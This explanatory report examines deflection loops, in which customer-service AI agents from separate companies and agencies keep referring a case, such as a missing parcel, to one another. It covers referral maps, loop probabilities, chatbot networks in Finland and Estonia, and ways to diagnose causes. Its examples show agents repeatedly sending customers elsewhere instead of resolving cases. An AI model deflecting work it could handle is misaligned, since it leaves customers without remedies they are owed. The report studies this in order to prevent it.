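# Deflection loops: when AI agents from different organizations refer cases to each other

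## What a deflection loop is

A deflection loop is a series of referrals that returns a customer's case to an organization that has already held it, with nothing new for that organization to decide on. Such loops are older than computers and occur, for example, when two public offices send a person to each other. They now involve AI because companies use AI agents to deal with customers. An *agent* here is an AI system that handles cases for one organization or one customer and can act on a case or refer it elsewhere. An agent that consistently applies a rule, even a sensible one, will send the same person away each time they return.

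Suppose a carrier's tracking page lists a parcel as delivered, but the buyer has not received it. The buyer asks the retailer's agent for a refund. That agent refers the buyer to the carrier, which has the delivery records. The carrier's agent finds a completed delivery and, since the buyer wants money back, refers the buyer to the payment provider. The payment provider's agent says buyers should contact the seller first, and refers the buyer to the retailer. The tracking page still lists the parcel as delivered, so the retailer's agent refers the buyer to the carrier again.

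The parcel is invented, but companies publish rules very much like these, and it is hard to fault any of them alone.

### Three defensible rules

In *My order is marked as delivered, but I haven't received it*, the retailer Tekla Fabrics asks buyers to contact the carrier because the carrier has the most accurate information about the delivery, including the scan details. The shop will help with the next steps once the carrier has investigated and confirmed the loss. This is reasonable, since a shop that refunded every such complaint unchecked would pay for many parcels that a neighbor had taken in. Red Letters' *My package says delivered but I can't seem to find it anywhere?* says more bluntly that the carrier works independently once a package has left the shop, so the buyer should file any claim with the carrier.

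The carrier's customer, however, is usually the sender. Canada Post lets only the sender start a claim and seek compensation for a missing package. In *My item is shown as delivered but it hasn't been?*, Royal Mail tells recipients to contact the sender, who will then make enquiries with Royal Mail. This also makes sense, because a carrier that compensated recipients directly might pay for a parcel that the shop had already refunded. Carriers less often send the buyer to the payment provider, as the carrier's agent does in the example, but the advice is reasonable. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer organization, suggests that buyers ask their bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment, if a shop refuses to refund a lost delivery.

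The first step in PayPal's *Get help with an order you didn't receive* is to contact the seller, because most sellers will help to trace the purchase or arrange a replacement. If that fails, the buyer can open a dispute, which gives the two sides 20 days to settle, and can then escalate it to a claim that PayPal investigates and decides. Under this procedure, a buyer gets stuck only if the payment provider's agent keeps acting as if the buyer hasn't contacted the seller, as the agent in the example does.

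Two of these rules are enough to create a loop. Tekla Fabrics refers the buyer to the carrier, and Royal Mail, as the carrier, refers the buyer to the sender, which is the shop. This pairing is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that it has happened to a buyer. Deadlines continue to run during the referrals. Tekla Fabrics asks buyers to contact the carrier within seven days of the stated delivery date, and a PayPal dispute closes permanently after 20 days if neither side takes further action. A buyer who is referred back and forth for three weeks may have fewer remedies than at the start.

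The law sometimes makes one party responsible for a missing delivery. *My delivery or online order hasn't arrived, what can I do?*, from the UK consumer organization Which?, explains that the Consumer Rights Act makes the retailer responsible for safe delivery, so buyers should complain to the retailer, not the courier. The position in the United States is more arguable. Moneywise cites a section of the Uniform Commercial Code under which the risk of loss can pass to the buyer once the carrier has properly tendered the goods at their destination. But even the clear UK rule only settles who is liable for the loss. It does not assign the case to anyone, and a retailer's agent can keep referring the buyer to the carrier for "delivery details" without denying liability.

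### The basic terms

A *case* is the buyer's problem from first contact to final answer, whoever handles it. If three companies each open a ticket for the same problem, all three tickets belong to one case.

A *referral* is a statement to the customer or another agent that the case belongs elsewhere, whether or not anyone there accepts it. A *handoff* is a transfer in which the receiver accepts responsibility for the case. After one full round, the buyer has had three referrals and no handoff. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI coding agents, makes a similar distinction. It describes a handoff as "a persisted state transition, not a message saying 'your turn,'" which means that a lasting record has to change. For the parcel, that could mean that the carrier opens an investigation under its own reference and the retailer can see that it has done so. Under the procedure in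 FedEx's *What do I do if I received a delivery notification*, recipients can report a missing package themselves and receive a case number. This shows that FedEx has accepted responsibility for the search, though not necessarily for the refund.

The *owner* is the organization that must move the case forward until it resolves the case or another organization accepts it. The online marketplace Mercari behaves like an owner. Under its policy *What to Do If Your Item Is Marked as Delivered*, Mercari pauses the transaction, contacts the carrier so the buyer doesn't have to, and refunds the buyer if it cannot confirm delivery.

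*Deflection* means ending a contact without resolving the case, either by referring the customer elsewhere or by pointing them to self-service. A single deflection may do no harm. It becomes part of a *deflection loop* when referrals bring the case back to an earlier holder that has nothing new to base a decision on.

In a *stalemate*, by contrast, no organization passes the case on, because each waits for another to act first. Suppose the shop will act only once the carrier has confirmed the loss, as at Tekla Fabrics, and the carrier will open a claim only when the sender asks for one, as at Canada Post. If the shop never asks, nothing happens, even if both follow their rules.

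A case is *unowned* when no organization currently has a duty to move it forward. Looping cases are often unowned, but a case can be one without being the other. If the buyer gives up after the first referral and no company has to follow up, the case is unowned although it never looped. A parcel case in the UK can loop even when the retailer legally owns it, because the retailer's agent does not treat it as the retailer's responsibility.

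### Returns, repetitions and refusals

A case can return to an earlier holder without being in a loop. Suppose the carrier checks where its driver scanned the parcel, finds that the driver left it two streets away, and confirms this to the buyer in writing. The buyer then goes back to the retailer. This is a justified return, because the retailer now has evidence that it lacked before. Amazon's *Find a Missing Package that Shows as Delivered* describes a similar process. Buyers may check with the carrier, and if the parcel is still missing and Amazon shipped it, they can come back to Amazon within 30 days of the expected delivery.

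What counts as new depends on the receiver's rules. Elapsed time can count. Royal Mail asks for an extra day after a delivery scan, and Amazon asks for 48 hours, because parcels are sometimes scanned as delivered too early. A buyer who returns after the wait has met a condition. A seller's refusal isn't new to the carrier, because it doesn't help find the parcel, but at PayPal the same refusal moves the buyer from the first step to a dispute. If a payment provider's agent tells this buyer to "contact the seller", it turns a justified return into a loop.

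An agent that repeats itself is a different problem from a deflection loop. If the buyer asks the carrier's agent the same question three times and gets the same tracking link each time, the case has never left the carrier, and the carrier can find the fault in its own records.

A plain refusal is not a loop either, because it gives the buyer a decision to appeal against, which a loop does not. One buyer quoted in Which?'s *Christmas delivery disasters* lost a £350 pushchair that the courier Yodel had delivered to the wrong address. The retailer answered that someone had signed for it, and the buyer got neither the money nor the pushchair. That decision may well have been wrong, but a buyer can take it to a bank or a court. The distinction can blur in practice. Red Letters refers buyers to the carrier and, in the same notice, disclaims responsibility for lost and stolen packages, which amounts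 to both a referral and a refusal.

### Why separate organizations make it harder

Loops also occur inside a single company, for instance when billing sends a customer to technical support and technical support sends the customer back, but there someone has the power to end the loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this arrangement singular governance, meaning that one organization governs every agent and can change any of them. In the customer-facing company systems that the study describes, a router agent typically passes the customer's full original request to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time. The company can log the whole path, and both teams answer to the same management.

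When the agents belong to different companies, no common manager can order the carrier to take the parcel case or the retailer to keep it. Each company can see only its own logs and monitoring, a condition that Reid and colleagues call cross-organisational opacity. The companies also have separate budgets, so whichever one accepts the case pays for the search and perhaps for the refund, while referring it costs almost nothing. That difference can encourage referrals even when both companies act in good faith.

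Confidentiality further limits what each company can see. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) works through a design in which an airline's agent books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. Because of commercial secrecy, each hotel sees only its own exchange with the airline, so only the airline can put the three deals together. In the parcel case, the buyer is in roughly the airline's position, as the only party to all three conversations. But the airline has a budget and can choose among suppliers, while the buyer can only tell one agent what the other two replied, which that agent usually can't check. Each company's own records show a short, polite contact that ended with a correct answer.

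Organizations are separated here by authority, not legal form. Reid and colleagues treat a division, or even a team, as an organization when it is its own governing unit. Two departments of one bank with separate budgets and systems may therefore be more like the parcel case than they seem, although they share a chief executive and the retailer and the carrier do not.

### Where the agents meet

Reid and colleagues define an agent as a system in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step, acts through its tools, and observes the result. A program that answers each question once from a script would not qualify. For deflection loops, this cycle matters less than the ability to refer customers elsewhere, which a simple chatbot can do as well as a sophisticated agent. Customer-facing agents tend to have little freedom. Some follow a handbook of standard procedures and decline to answer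 when they find no relevant source.

The parcel example has the simplest setting, in which a customer takes the case from one company's agent to the next. Some governments have a variant in which linked chatbots pass questions between agencies.

In another setting, the customer also has an agent. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' own agents are starting to use companies' customer services. TianPan.co's *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots*, a practitioner's blog post, describes how this might go wrong. A customer's purchasing agent opens a ticket about an invoice, the supplier's support agent answers with the refund policy, and the two exchange messages eleven times before the thread ends. Neither agent has broken its own rules, and neither company notices until the customer's finance chief asks about the missing credit. The scenario is an illustration, not data, but it shows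 one effect of replacing a human buyer with software. Unlike software, a human eventually gets tired or angry, which either ends the loop or makes it visible.

Agents may also contact each other directly, with no customer in between, through purpose-built communication protocols. The airline and its hotels are an example, though Eberhardt and Habiba had a design and a test sandbox, not a commercial system in use. This kind of contact is still mostly in the future. In the deployments that Reid and colleagues surveyed in mid-2026, the other party was usually a person. Walmart's negotiating agents, for example, deal with human suppliers, and freight-booking agents deal largely with human carriers.

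### The state of the evidence

Few loops between AI agents of separate organizations have been documented, and there seems to be no count of how often they happen. According to Reid and colleagues, real-world data on agent failures of any kind are scarce, because public databases include harms only once they are public and companies worry about their reputations. Loops are also less likely to be recorded as incidents than a failure such as an agent deleting a company's database. When a parcel case circulates among three companies, each company records its part as a closed contact.

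This report has to rely on other kinds of evidence. Linked public-sector chatbots are probably the closest match, since separate agencies are responsible for the cases. Experiments with groups of agents allow more control. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), for example, a reviewer with the full record identifies what is blocking a request, a second step writes a handoff note, and a separate agent chooses an action from the note without seeing the full policy. A set-up like this can isolate what information is lost in the note. But the resources are synthetic and one research team set all the rules, so the experiment lacks the separate budgets and interests of the parcel case.

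Evidence on customer-service automation comes from real customers, but nearly always concerns one company at a time. Small (2026), in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots*, reports a finding by the survey company Qualtrics that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, a failure rate four times that of AI use in general. That figure covers disappointment of any kind, not just loops. Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence* (2026) contains accounts of UK consumers caught in endless loops by the automated services of banks, couriers and others. Resolver, a complaints service, had asked the public for such stories, so they show that consumers experience these loops but not how often. Research on workflows and ticket routing can follow many requests from team to team, but usually within one organization.

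Companies such as Tekla Fabrics and Royal Mail publish exact rules, so anyone can compare them to see where a case would go if every agent followed its instructions. The comparison doesn't show whether the agents actually follow those instructions.

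## Mapping who accepts a case and who passes it on

A loop between two companies is easy to spot from their published rules, but spotting one is much harder with a dozen organizations and a hundred kinds of case. It helps to draw a *referral map*, a diagram that shows which organizations accept a given type of case and where the others send it.

### Drawing the map

Mapping begins with a list of case types, each narrow enough that any given organization treats all cases of that type alike. "Missing parcel" is too broad, because a retailer may refund a parcel that never left the depot but not one that the carrier has scanned as delivered. The definition of a type should cover everything an organization's rule depends on, including what the buyer has already done. At PayPal, for example, a missing parcel becomes a different case type once the buyer has contacted the seller.

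Someone then asks each organization when it accepts a case of this type and where it sends the customer otherwise. An answer like "We will help once the carrier has confirmed the loss" is a referral to the carrier for now, but it also means the organization accepts a different case type, in which the carrier has already confirmed the loss. "Please contact the relevant company" names no target, so the map should show a gap. If a company won't answer, its help pages often contain the rule.

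On the diagram, each organization is a point. Each one that accepts the case has a mark, and each of the others has an arrow to the organization it refers the case to. A table can show the same information for several case types at once. The table here uses invented rules.

| Case type | Retailer | Carrier | Payment provider | Where the case ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item arrived broken | Accepts | Refers to retailer | Refers to retailer | With the retailer |
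| Tracking shows delivery, buyer has no parcel | Refers to carrier | Refers to payment provider | Refers to retailer | Nowhere: a cycle |
| Same, but the carrier has confirmed the loss in writing | Accepts | Refers to retailer | Refers to retailer | With the retailer |
| Tracking shows delivery, buyer has no parcel, retailer has closed down | No reply | Refers to retailer | Accepts | With the payment provider, but only if the buyer starts there |

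The quickest check is whether anyone accepts a given type of case. Nobody accepts the ordinary missing parcel, and changing where each agent refers it cannot fix that. If the carrier sent buyers to the retailer instead of the payment provider, the cycle would only get shorter. At least one of the three has to change its acceptance rule.

If an organization accepts the case, the next step is to check whether every route leads to it by following the arrows from each of the other organizations. The case of the parcel from the closed-down shop fails this check because the carrier keeps sending the buyer to the shop, although the payment provider would take the case.

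If each organization has only one arrow, all this can be done by hand. If an organization names several possible targets, such as "your bank or the carrier", it has several arrows, and a cycle in the map then shows only that a loop is possible. Standard algorithms find these cycles quickly even in large maps, and collecting the rules takes far longer than searching them.

The map shows the loops that the stated rules produce, but not those caused by errors, such as when an agent mistakes a confirmed loss for an unconfirmed one and applies the wrong row.

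### Why fixed rules end in one of three ways

Suppose each agent follows a fixed rule, based only on the case, for whether to accept it, refer it to one particular organization, or do neither. If nothing about the case changes along the way, it must end in one of three ways.

A case may reach an organization that accepts it, or a dead end, which is an organization that neither accepts it nor names a target. Otherwise it keeps moving, and because the network is finite, it must eventually return to an organization that has already held it. With three organizations, three referrals make four stops, so at least one organization has held the case twice. On the second visit, its agent applies the same rule to the same case and makes the same referral. The agents after it also repeat their referrals, so the case circulates forever.

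In a network of *n* organizations, a case that has been referred *n* times without being accepted will never be accepted, so *n* is a natural starting point for choosing a limit on referrals.

The cycle does not have to include the organization where the case began. For example, a bank might refer a buyer to the retailer, and the retailer and the carrier might then refer the buyer to each other. The bank referred the buyer into the loop, but the case never comes back to the bank.

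The argument fails if any of its assumptions fails, which is useful to designers. An agent whose rule considers where the case has been can act differently when the case returns. If the carrier adds a driver's photograph to the file, the case may move to a row of the table that has an acceptor. An agent whose decisions are partly random may accept a case it refused an hour earlier, and the effect of this randomness can be calculated.

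### How many cases circulate

Suppose the retailer's agent accepts half of all missing-parcel cases, the carrier's agent 20% and the payment provider's agent 30%. Each refers the rest to the next company in the circle. If the three decisions are independent, the probability that a case goes through a full round without acceptance is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28.

What happens to this 28% depends on how the agents treat a case that comes back.

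If each visit is a fresh draw, the agents again refuse 28% of the returning cases, so about 8% of all cases are still moving after two rounds and about 2% after three. Every case finds an acceptor eventually. For a buyer who starts at the retailer, the probability of a first referral is 0.5, of a second 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and of a third 0.28. These add up to an average of 1.18 referrals in the first round. With probability 0.28 the buyer is then back at the start, so the average total *E* satisfies

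*E* = 1.18 + 0.28*E*, which gives *E* = 1.18 / 0.72 ≈ 1.64.

A buyer who starts at the carrier, the company least likely to accept, needs about 2.28 referrals on average.

If each agent instead repeats its first answer, 28% of cases circulate forever. The other 72% find an acceptor in the first round, after an average of 0.47 referrals. Measured by accepted cases alone, this network looks better than the one that resolves every case, because the average leaves out the cases that circulate forever.

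Agents that match a question to a stored answer or follow a written procedure tend to respond the same way each time they receive the same case. The European Commission's *Architecture for public service chatbots* (2019) notes that the possible responses of a chatbot with predefined answers are known in advance, while a generative chatbot's responses are uncertain. At a telephone help desk, the response can change from call to call because the buyer reaches a different person each time.

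Agents built on large language models fall somewhere in between. Such an agent may well change its decision on a borderline case, especially if the buyer words the question differently. But if the company's policy plainly excludes the case, the agent will probably refuse it every time and change only the wording of the refusal. A company that tests its agent for consistency also removes the randomness that would let some cases escape the loop. For agents with written policies, it seems safer to assume that they will repeat their decisions.

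One unpredictable agent is enough to end every loop in the example. If the retailer's and carrier's agents always repeat their earlier decision on a case, while the payment provider's agent decides afresh each time, the payment provider eventually accepts all the cases that the other two refuse, which are 40% of the total. But this takes nine referrals on average, and few buyers would keep going that long.

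The 28% figure also assumes that the three companies decide independently, which they probably don't. A scan that shows a completed delivery, for example, makes all three more reluctant to accept a case. At worst, the carrier and the payment provider refuse every case the retailer refuses, and half of all cases circulate. At best, none do, because the acceptance rates of 50%, 20% and 30% add up to 100%, so the companies could divide all the cases among themselves. With these acceptance rates, the loop rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 50%. Narrowing that range requires knowing which cases each company refuses, which the map records.

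### Letting a router choose

In the parcel example, each agent chooses where to refer a case. A network can instead use a router, software that decides which agent should receive a question. The Publications Office of the EU's *Study on Interoperability of Public Institution Chatbots* (2025) compares several ways of doing this for public agencies.

The router can use a directory that lists every chatbot in the network, along with its subjects and the kinds of question it can answer. This resembles a referral map, but it lists topics rather than acceptance rules. Alternatively, the router can send each question to all the chatbots, which reply with a score for how well they could answer it. Polling saves the institutions from building and maintaining a shared directory, but it is slower because the router has to wait for all the replies.

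Either kind of router can be placed in different parts of a network. In a centralized network, every question goes to one shared router, even if the chatbot that received it could have answered. In a semi-centralized network, the chatbot that received the question tries to answer it first and uses the shared router only when its confidence is too low. In a decentralized network, each chatbot has its own router.

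A shared directory can contain a wrong entry, but every institution sees the same entries. If each institution keeps its own copy, the copies can become inconsistent, and the Publications Office study warns of communication errors between chatbots as a result. For example, if the tax office's copy lists a permit under the business registry and the registry's copy lists it under the tax office, the two chatbots will refer applicants to each other, even though each is following its directory correctly.

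Centralization has a different weakness, since a failure of the shared router can interrupt the whole network. A semi-centralized network suffers less because most questions never leave the first chatbot. The same study describes a planned network for twelve European tax administrations, which chose a central hub. Each country would keep its own tax information up to date for the others to retrieve. The planners expected separate copies in every national chatbot to cost more and go out of date.

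Governments seem more willing to share a system that routes requests between chatbots than to share a single chatbot. At a May 2019 workshop described in the European Commission study, representatives of member states rejected the idea of one chatbot for all European public services because of the cost, the coordination it would need and the loss of independence. They found it more plausible to connect national chatbots through a common layer.

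The semi-centralized design can produce a loop that the other two are less prone to. The router chooses a chatbot based on its directory entry, but the chatbot then applies its own threshold for accepting the question. If the entry overstates what the chatbot can do, the chatbot passes the question back to the router. If the question and directory haven't changed, the router will choose the same chatbot again unless its designers exclude chatbots that have already declined.

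A stricter way to prevent returns is to allow referrals in one direction only. The Publications Office study calls this a one-directional flow. The chatbot that receives the question can request an answer from a second chatbot, but the second cannot send questions back. Two chatbots connected this way cannot form a cycle, but a person who starts with the second chatbot gets no help from the first.

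### What a confidence threshold decides

The *confidence threshold* is the lowest score at which a chatbot may answer. If several chatbots reach it, the one with the highest score answers. The Publications Office study proposes a default of 70%, which each network can adjust. If three agencies' chatbots return scores of 62%, 55% and 40%, none may answer at a threshold of 70%, but the first may at 60%. Raising the threshold therefore reduces wrong answers but leaves more cases unowned.

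The score estimates whether a chatbot can answer a question, not whether its organization will take on the case. In the parcel example, the carrier's agent recognizes a missing parcel and answers by telling the customer to contact the payment provider, so it could score 95% on every such case. A router that picks the highest score would send all the missing-parcel cases to the carrier, which would accept few of them.

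Scores from separately trained chatbots may not be comparable either. If one agency's chatbot tends to rate questions at 90% that another would rate at 60%, that agency will receive cases that belong elsewhere.

Designers also have to decide what happens when no chatbot reaches the threshold. In the EU study's own two-chatbot trial, the router answers "unknown", which at least makes the gap visible, but somebody still has to act on it. Singapore's AlphabotSG draws on the knowledge of many government agencies, and if none has a confident answer, a language model writes the best reply it can, according to the Publications Office study. This ends the search, and the reply may be good enough for a general question. But if the case needs a decision, the person has an answer that no agency has agreed to act on.

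### Finland's three chatbots

The best-documented network of this kind was Starting up Smoothly, a Finnish service for foreigners who wanted to start a business. They typically had to deal with three agencies, each with its own chatbot: the Finnish Immigration Service (Kamu), the Tax Administration (VeroBot) and the Patent and Registration Office (PatRek), which registers companies. Development began in March 2018 with Kamu and VeroBot, and PatRek joined that August. The Finnish Tax Administration's *Have you met Kamu, PatRek and VeroBot?* (2018) announced the public trial on November 29, 2018. The trial was the Finnish agencies' first test of a service in which several chatbots answered customers together.

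All three chatbots ran on the same commercial software, from boost.ai, but each agency wrote its own content and trained its own chatbot. Each chatbot had a dispatcher, which the agencies called its brain. When someone asked Kamu a question, its dispatcher sent the question to every chatbot in the network, and each returned a score for how likely it was to have an answer. If VeroBot scored higher and passed the threshold, the user saw an offer to switch to VeroBot. If the user agreed, VeroBot received the question directly and answered in the same window under a new name and color. The Publications Office study compares this to a decentralized directory, but polling every chatbot for a score is closer to the study's description of routing without a catalogue.

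The agencies distinguished three kinds of transfer. In a reactive transfer, the current chatbot had no answer and the dispatcher predicted which one would. A proactive transfer was written into the dialogue. For example, PatRek told a user who was setting up a company that taxes would come next and offered to transfer them to VeroBot. In a manual transfer, the user asked for a chatbot or an agency by name.

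From November 2018 to June 2019, the three chatbots had over 53,000 conversations and made more than 3,100 transfers, or roughly one for every 17 conversations. Reactive transfers made up 72% of the total and proactive ones 12%, which leaves about 16% for manual transfers. Most of the people who switched had not chosen an agency themselves. The dispatcher chose one based on their question, so they would probably not notice if it picked the wrong one.

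The Publications Office study, which takes these figures from the agencies' own evaluation, reports no loop rate, but the totals set a rough upper limit. A loop takes at least two transfers, so at most about 1,550 conversations, or 3%, can have contained one. This limit covers only transfers inside the chat window. If VeroBot told someone to telephone the immigration service, the figures don't include that referral.

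User tests in November 2018 revealed technical problems, but people switched between the chatbots without hesitation. The agencies had assumed from the start that customers should know which agency they were dealing with, so that they wouldn't later turn to the wrong office. The agencies concluded that the chatbots should stay distinct, though they never tested a single chatbot with one name.

The network continued after its trial, but VeroBot left in 2021. Aino, a chatbot from the center that supports Finland's regional business and employment offices, joined in 2022, and the service expanded to cover foreigners looking for work. The network closed in 2024. The participants had found the connection very useful, but it was hard to maintain because every agency had to use the same software.

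A departure like VeroBot's changes the referral map immediately. There may no longer be an agent that accepts questions about company tax, and any proactive transfer that still offers the missing chatbot will fail. A network therefore has to recheck its map whenever a member joins, leaves or changes its rules.

The Finnish network provides limited evidence about deflection loops because its chatbots mainly gave information. An agency that accepted a question had to answer it, not pay a refund, so it had little reason to send people away. No one has published deflection rates for this network, and they would probably understate how often agents deflect cases when accepting them costs money.

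### Estonia's Bürokratt

Estonia is attempting something similar for its whole public sector. The Information System Authority (RIA) develops and manages Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on the websites of public authorities. Its vision paper dates from February 2020. Interoperable Europe's *Government Virtual Assistant Bürokratt* describes an ambition to offer all of the government's roughly 3,000 e-services through the assistant. A referral map for that network would need at least one row per service, and many more if the rules depend on the applicant's circumstances.

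Bürokratt is in use now, although the Publications Office study suggested that it might be inactive in 2024. According to the OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an AI policy database entry updated in November 2026, the assistant was running in 22 public-sector service environments as of March 2026. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports a figure of 18 organizations in October 2025, citing Estonia's chief data officer. The two counts may not use the same unit. RIA's procurement plan, *Riigi Infosüsteemi Ameti hankeplaan 2026* (2026), includes 24-month framework contracts for Bürokratt, one for development and one for maintenance, so the agency evidently expects the work to continue.

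Bürokratt's global classifier, the part that matters most for referrals, may still be unfinished. GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* reported on plans for this shared component, which would manage handovers between the assistants of different agencies. The classifier would put Bürokratt closer to the centralized designs than Finland's network was. RIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from June 2026, explains that Bürokratt directs people to a customer service representative if it cannot answer a question, which is simpler than making another referral.

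There seems to be no official figure for how many enquiries reach the wrong Estonian agency. According to the OECD entry, the project tracks how often people contact institutions and how many questions are answered correctly, while recognizing that a correct answer may not satisfy the person who asked. The share of correct answers would be a poor guide to loops, because if two agencies, each following its own rules, tell an applicant that the other is responsible, both answers could count as correct.

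## Finding out why an agent refers a case instead of taking it

A referral map can show that the carrier's agent refers missing-parcel cases to the payment provider, but not why. The agent's wording is a weak guide to the reason, because "Please contact your payment provider" reads the same whether the carrier's rules exclude the case, the agent cannot open a claim, or the carrier rewards short conversations. Each of these faults needs a different repair.

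A better method is to replay the case with one thing changed. The carrier gives a test copy of its agent the same messages with one addition, such as the record of an earlier contact, the power to open a claim, or a clearer rule, and checks whether the agent now accepts the case. The change that reverses the decision points to the cause. Agents built on language models can decide differently from one run to the next, so the carrier needs to replay each version several times.

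### Referrals that find the right person

Some referrals don't need fixing. In *Not My Bug!*, Guo and Zimmermann (2011) studied how Microsoft employees passed around bug reports for Windows Vista. They analyzed the whole Vista bug database and asked employees why a bug might change hands several times before someone fixed it. The 358 answers gave five main reasons: finding the root cause, unclear ownership, poor bug reports, disagreement over the right fix, and balancing workloads.

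Bug reports were most often reassigned to find the root cause. If a program crashes when someone clicks a button, the report usually goes to the button's owner first, but the fault may lie several layers below, in which case the report has to be reassigned. In a follow-up survey, employees judged on average that only 17.6% of reassignments did harm.

Even returns could help. If a bug went from one person to a second and straight back at the start of its history, it was 16% more likely than the average Vista bug to be successfully fixed. If it went on to a third person instead, it was only 5% more likely. Employees explained that an early return usually brought more information, such as better steps for reproducing the fault, which makes it a justified return rather than a loop. Bugs with a cycle at the end of their history were 3% to 12% less likely to be fixed than bugs with a cycle in general,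 often because people were arguing over whether to fix them at all. Such a cycle may happen because nobody wants the bug, and may not be the reason it stays unfixed.

All of these people worked for one company, and most wanted the product to work. Still, the result suggests that a company reviewing its log of parcel cases should investigate only the returns that add nothing.

### Gaps and overlaps between scopes

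One Vista employee described bugs on the boundary between the USB and portable devices teams, which moved back and forth while the teams decided who was at fault. The same can happen between organizations when each writes its scope alone. If the retailer covers parcels "lost in transit" and the carrier covers parcels "damaged or delayed", a parcel that is missing after a delivery scan arguably fits neither description. Where scopes overlap, both organizations could act, but each has reason to think the other should.

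When neither company's scope covers a case, the transcripts show both agents quoting their own rules correctly. Giving an agent more history or authority in a replay changes little, because its rules still exclude the case. Staff at the two companies also disagree when they decide the same case by hand. A more capable model will not help and may refer such cases more consistently. The companies have to agree on new wording for their scopes and on a default owner for cases that neither covers.

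A Microsoft employee who worked on Vista wrote that some teams played "bug pong", passing bugs back and forth to delay a fix until someone more important demanded it. Agents from different organizations may have no one above them both who can do that. Guo and Zimmermann built a statistical model of which bugs changed hands more than five times. The odds of this were about 40% lower, other things being equal, when the person who opened the bug and the first person assigned to it had the same manager. They attribute this to better communication within teams.

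### An outdated picture of the other organization

An agent can refer a case wrongly because its information about the receiving organization is out of date. For example, the carrier may have moved recipients' claims to a new department, or the payment provider may have shortened its deadline. If the retailer's agent is built on a language model and its instructions don't cover the carrier's procedures, it may also fill the gap from training data that is a year or more old.

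An agent may refer cases because its information about the receiver is outdated. This shows most clearly in the receiver's log, which records refusals of nearly every case of one type from that sender, often beginning on a particular date. In the sender's transcripts, the agent names a form, telephone number or deadline that no longer exists. When a case is replayed with the receiver's current rules, the agent chooses another target. The replay distinguishes outdated information from a gap in scopes, where the agent has nowhere to send the case even with accurate information.

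There is little direct evidence on how often agents make this mistake. The Vista study shows something similar in people. Bugs reported by employees who were just using test versions were reassigned an average of 3.14 times, compared with 2.4 times for bugs found by component and system tests. The employees often didn't know which component was at fault. One respondent said teams learned over time where to send bugs, but this requires feedback. Guo and Zimmermann point out that someone who assigns a bug to a colleague typically doesn't know when the colleague reassigns it.

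Feedback is even weaker between companies. A retailer's agent could send thousands of buyers to the wrong desk without any sign of trouble in the retailer's own records. Correcting the directory entry solves the immediate problem. To prevent similar problems, the receiver should tell the sender about each refusal and the reason for it, and each entry should have a date by which someone must confirm it.

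### Missing authority or data

Some agents recognize that a case belongs to their organization but can't act on it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which collects complaints about financial companies, described the effect on customers in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance*. It found that customers got stuck in "doom loops", often because the chatbot couldn't handle their problem.

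One person had received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account, and the company's online chat kept redirecting them to log in. An agent that can only look up account holders cannot help this person, even though the company is the right one to ask. The CFPB also criticized chatbots that answer a dispute by repeating the information the customer disputes. The carrier's agent in the parcel example does much the same when it cites the delivery scan.

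Complaints come from people with bad experiences, so they can't show how common this is. Many of the chatbots were simple programs that followed menus or keywords. Today's agents can do far more, but even a better model can't issue a refund without permission.

When an agent refers a case because it lacks the permissions to handle it, the log often shows a failed tool call just before the referral, or a request for an identifier that the customer cannot have. If the agent accepts the case in a replay with wider permissions, that was the cause. The remedy depends on who else has the authority. If the carrier's staff can open a claim for a recipient but its agent cannot, the agent should hand the case to the staff instead of sending the recipient to another company. If nobody at the carrier can open the claim, the referral may be justified.

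Companies have good reasons to restrict their agents, since an agent that can pay refunds could pay them to fraudsters. One compromise is to limit the amount, for example by letting the agent settle claims of up to £50 alone and pass larger ones to an employee.

### A returned case that looks new

An agent with no record of a buyer's first visit will apply its rule for first visits again on the second. One customer told the CFPB that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute. When no dispute appeared, a second chat agent confirmed that the first had not opened one and promised to do so, but could not give a case number. Two days later, the customer was explaining the problem to a third agent.

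A record is of no use to an agent that can't find it. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in EntCollabBench, a simulated company in which 11 agents staff six departments. Each agent can use only the tools for its own role and must ask a colleague for anything else. In one task, an agent had to update an existing incident, INC_051. It used a search function that expected another kind of number, found nothing, concluded that the incident did not exist, and created a new one, INC_101. Other agents then updated a personnel case, sent an email and linked a help article based on the wrong incident. Yu and colleagues saw several models make the same mistake with other records.

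An agent may refer a case because it hasn't found the record of the buyer's earlier contact. This is more likely between separate companies, because the retailer's system usually can't look up the carrier's claim number. The signs are a second case number for the same order and questions that the buyer has already answered. If the missing record is the cause, adding it in a replay changes the agent's decision. The companies then need an identifier that both can search for, and a rule that an agent whose search fails must search again or ask a question before it opens a new case. The record should include the last decision and its reason, because an agent that knows only that the buyer has called before cannot tell whether anything has changed.

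Better records may not be enough to explain why an agent refers a case. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a classification of how teams of agents fail. Six experts studied about 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 types of failure. OpenAI's o1 then labeled 1,642 transcripts from seven agent frameworks, mostly of programming and mathematics tasks. Its labels were 94% accurate in a check against human experts.

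Needless repetition of steps accounted for 15.7% of the failures, and failure to recognize that a task was complete accounted for 12.4%. Lost conversation history accounted for only 2.8%. (The 14 shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to be shares of all failures found, not of all transcripts.) If agents repeated steps mainly because they had forgotten them, lost history would probably have been more common. They seem often to have repeated steps that were still in their conversation history, so even an agent with a full record needs an explicit rule for when to stop.

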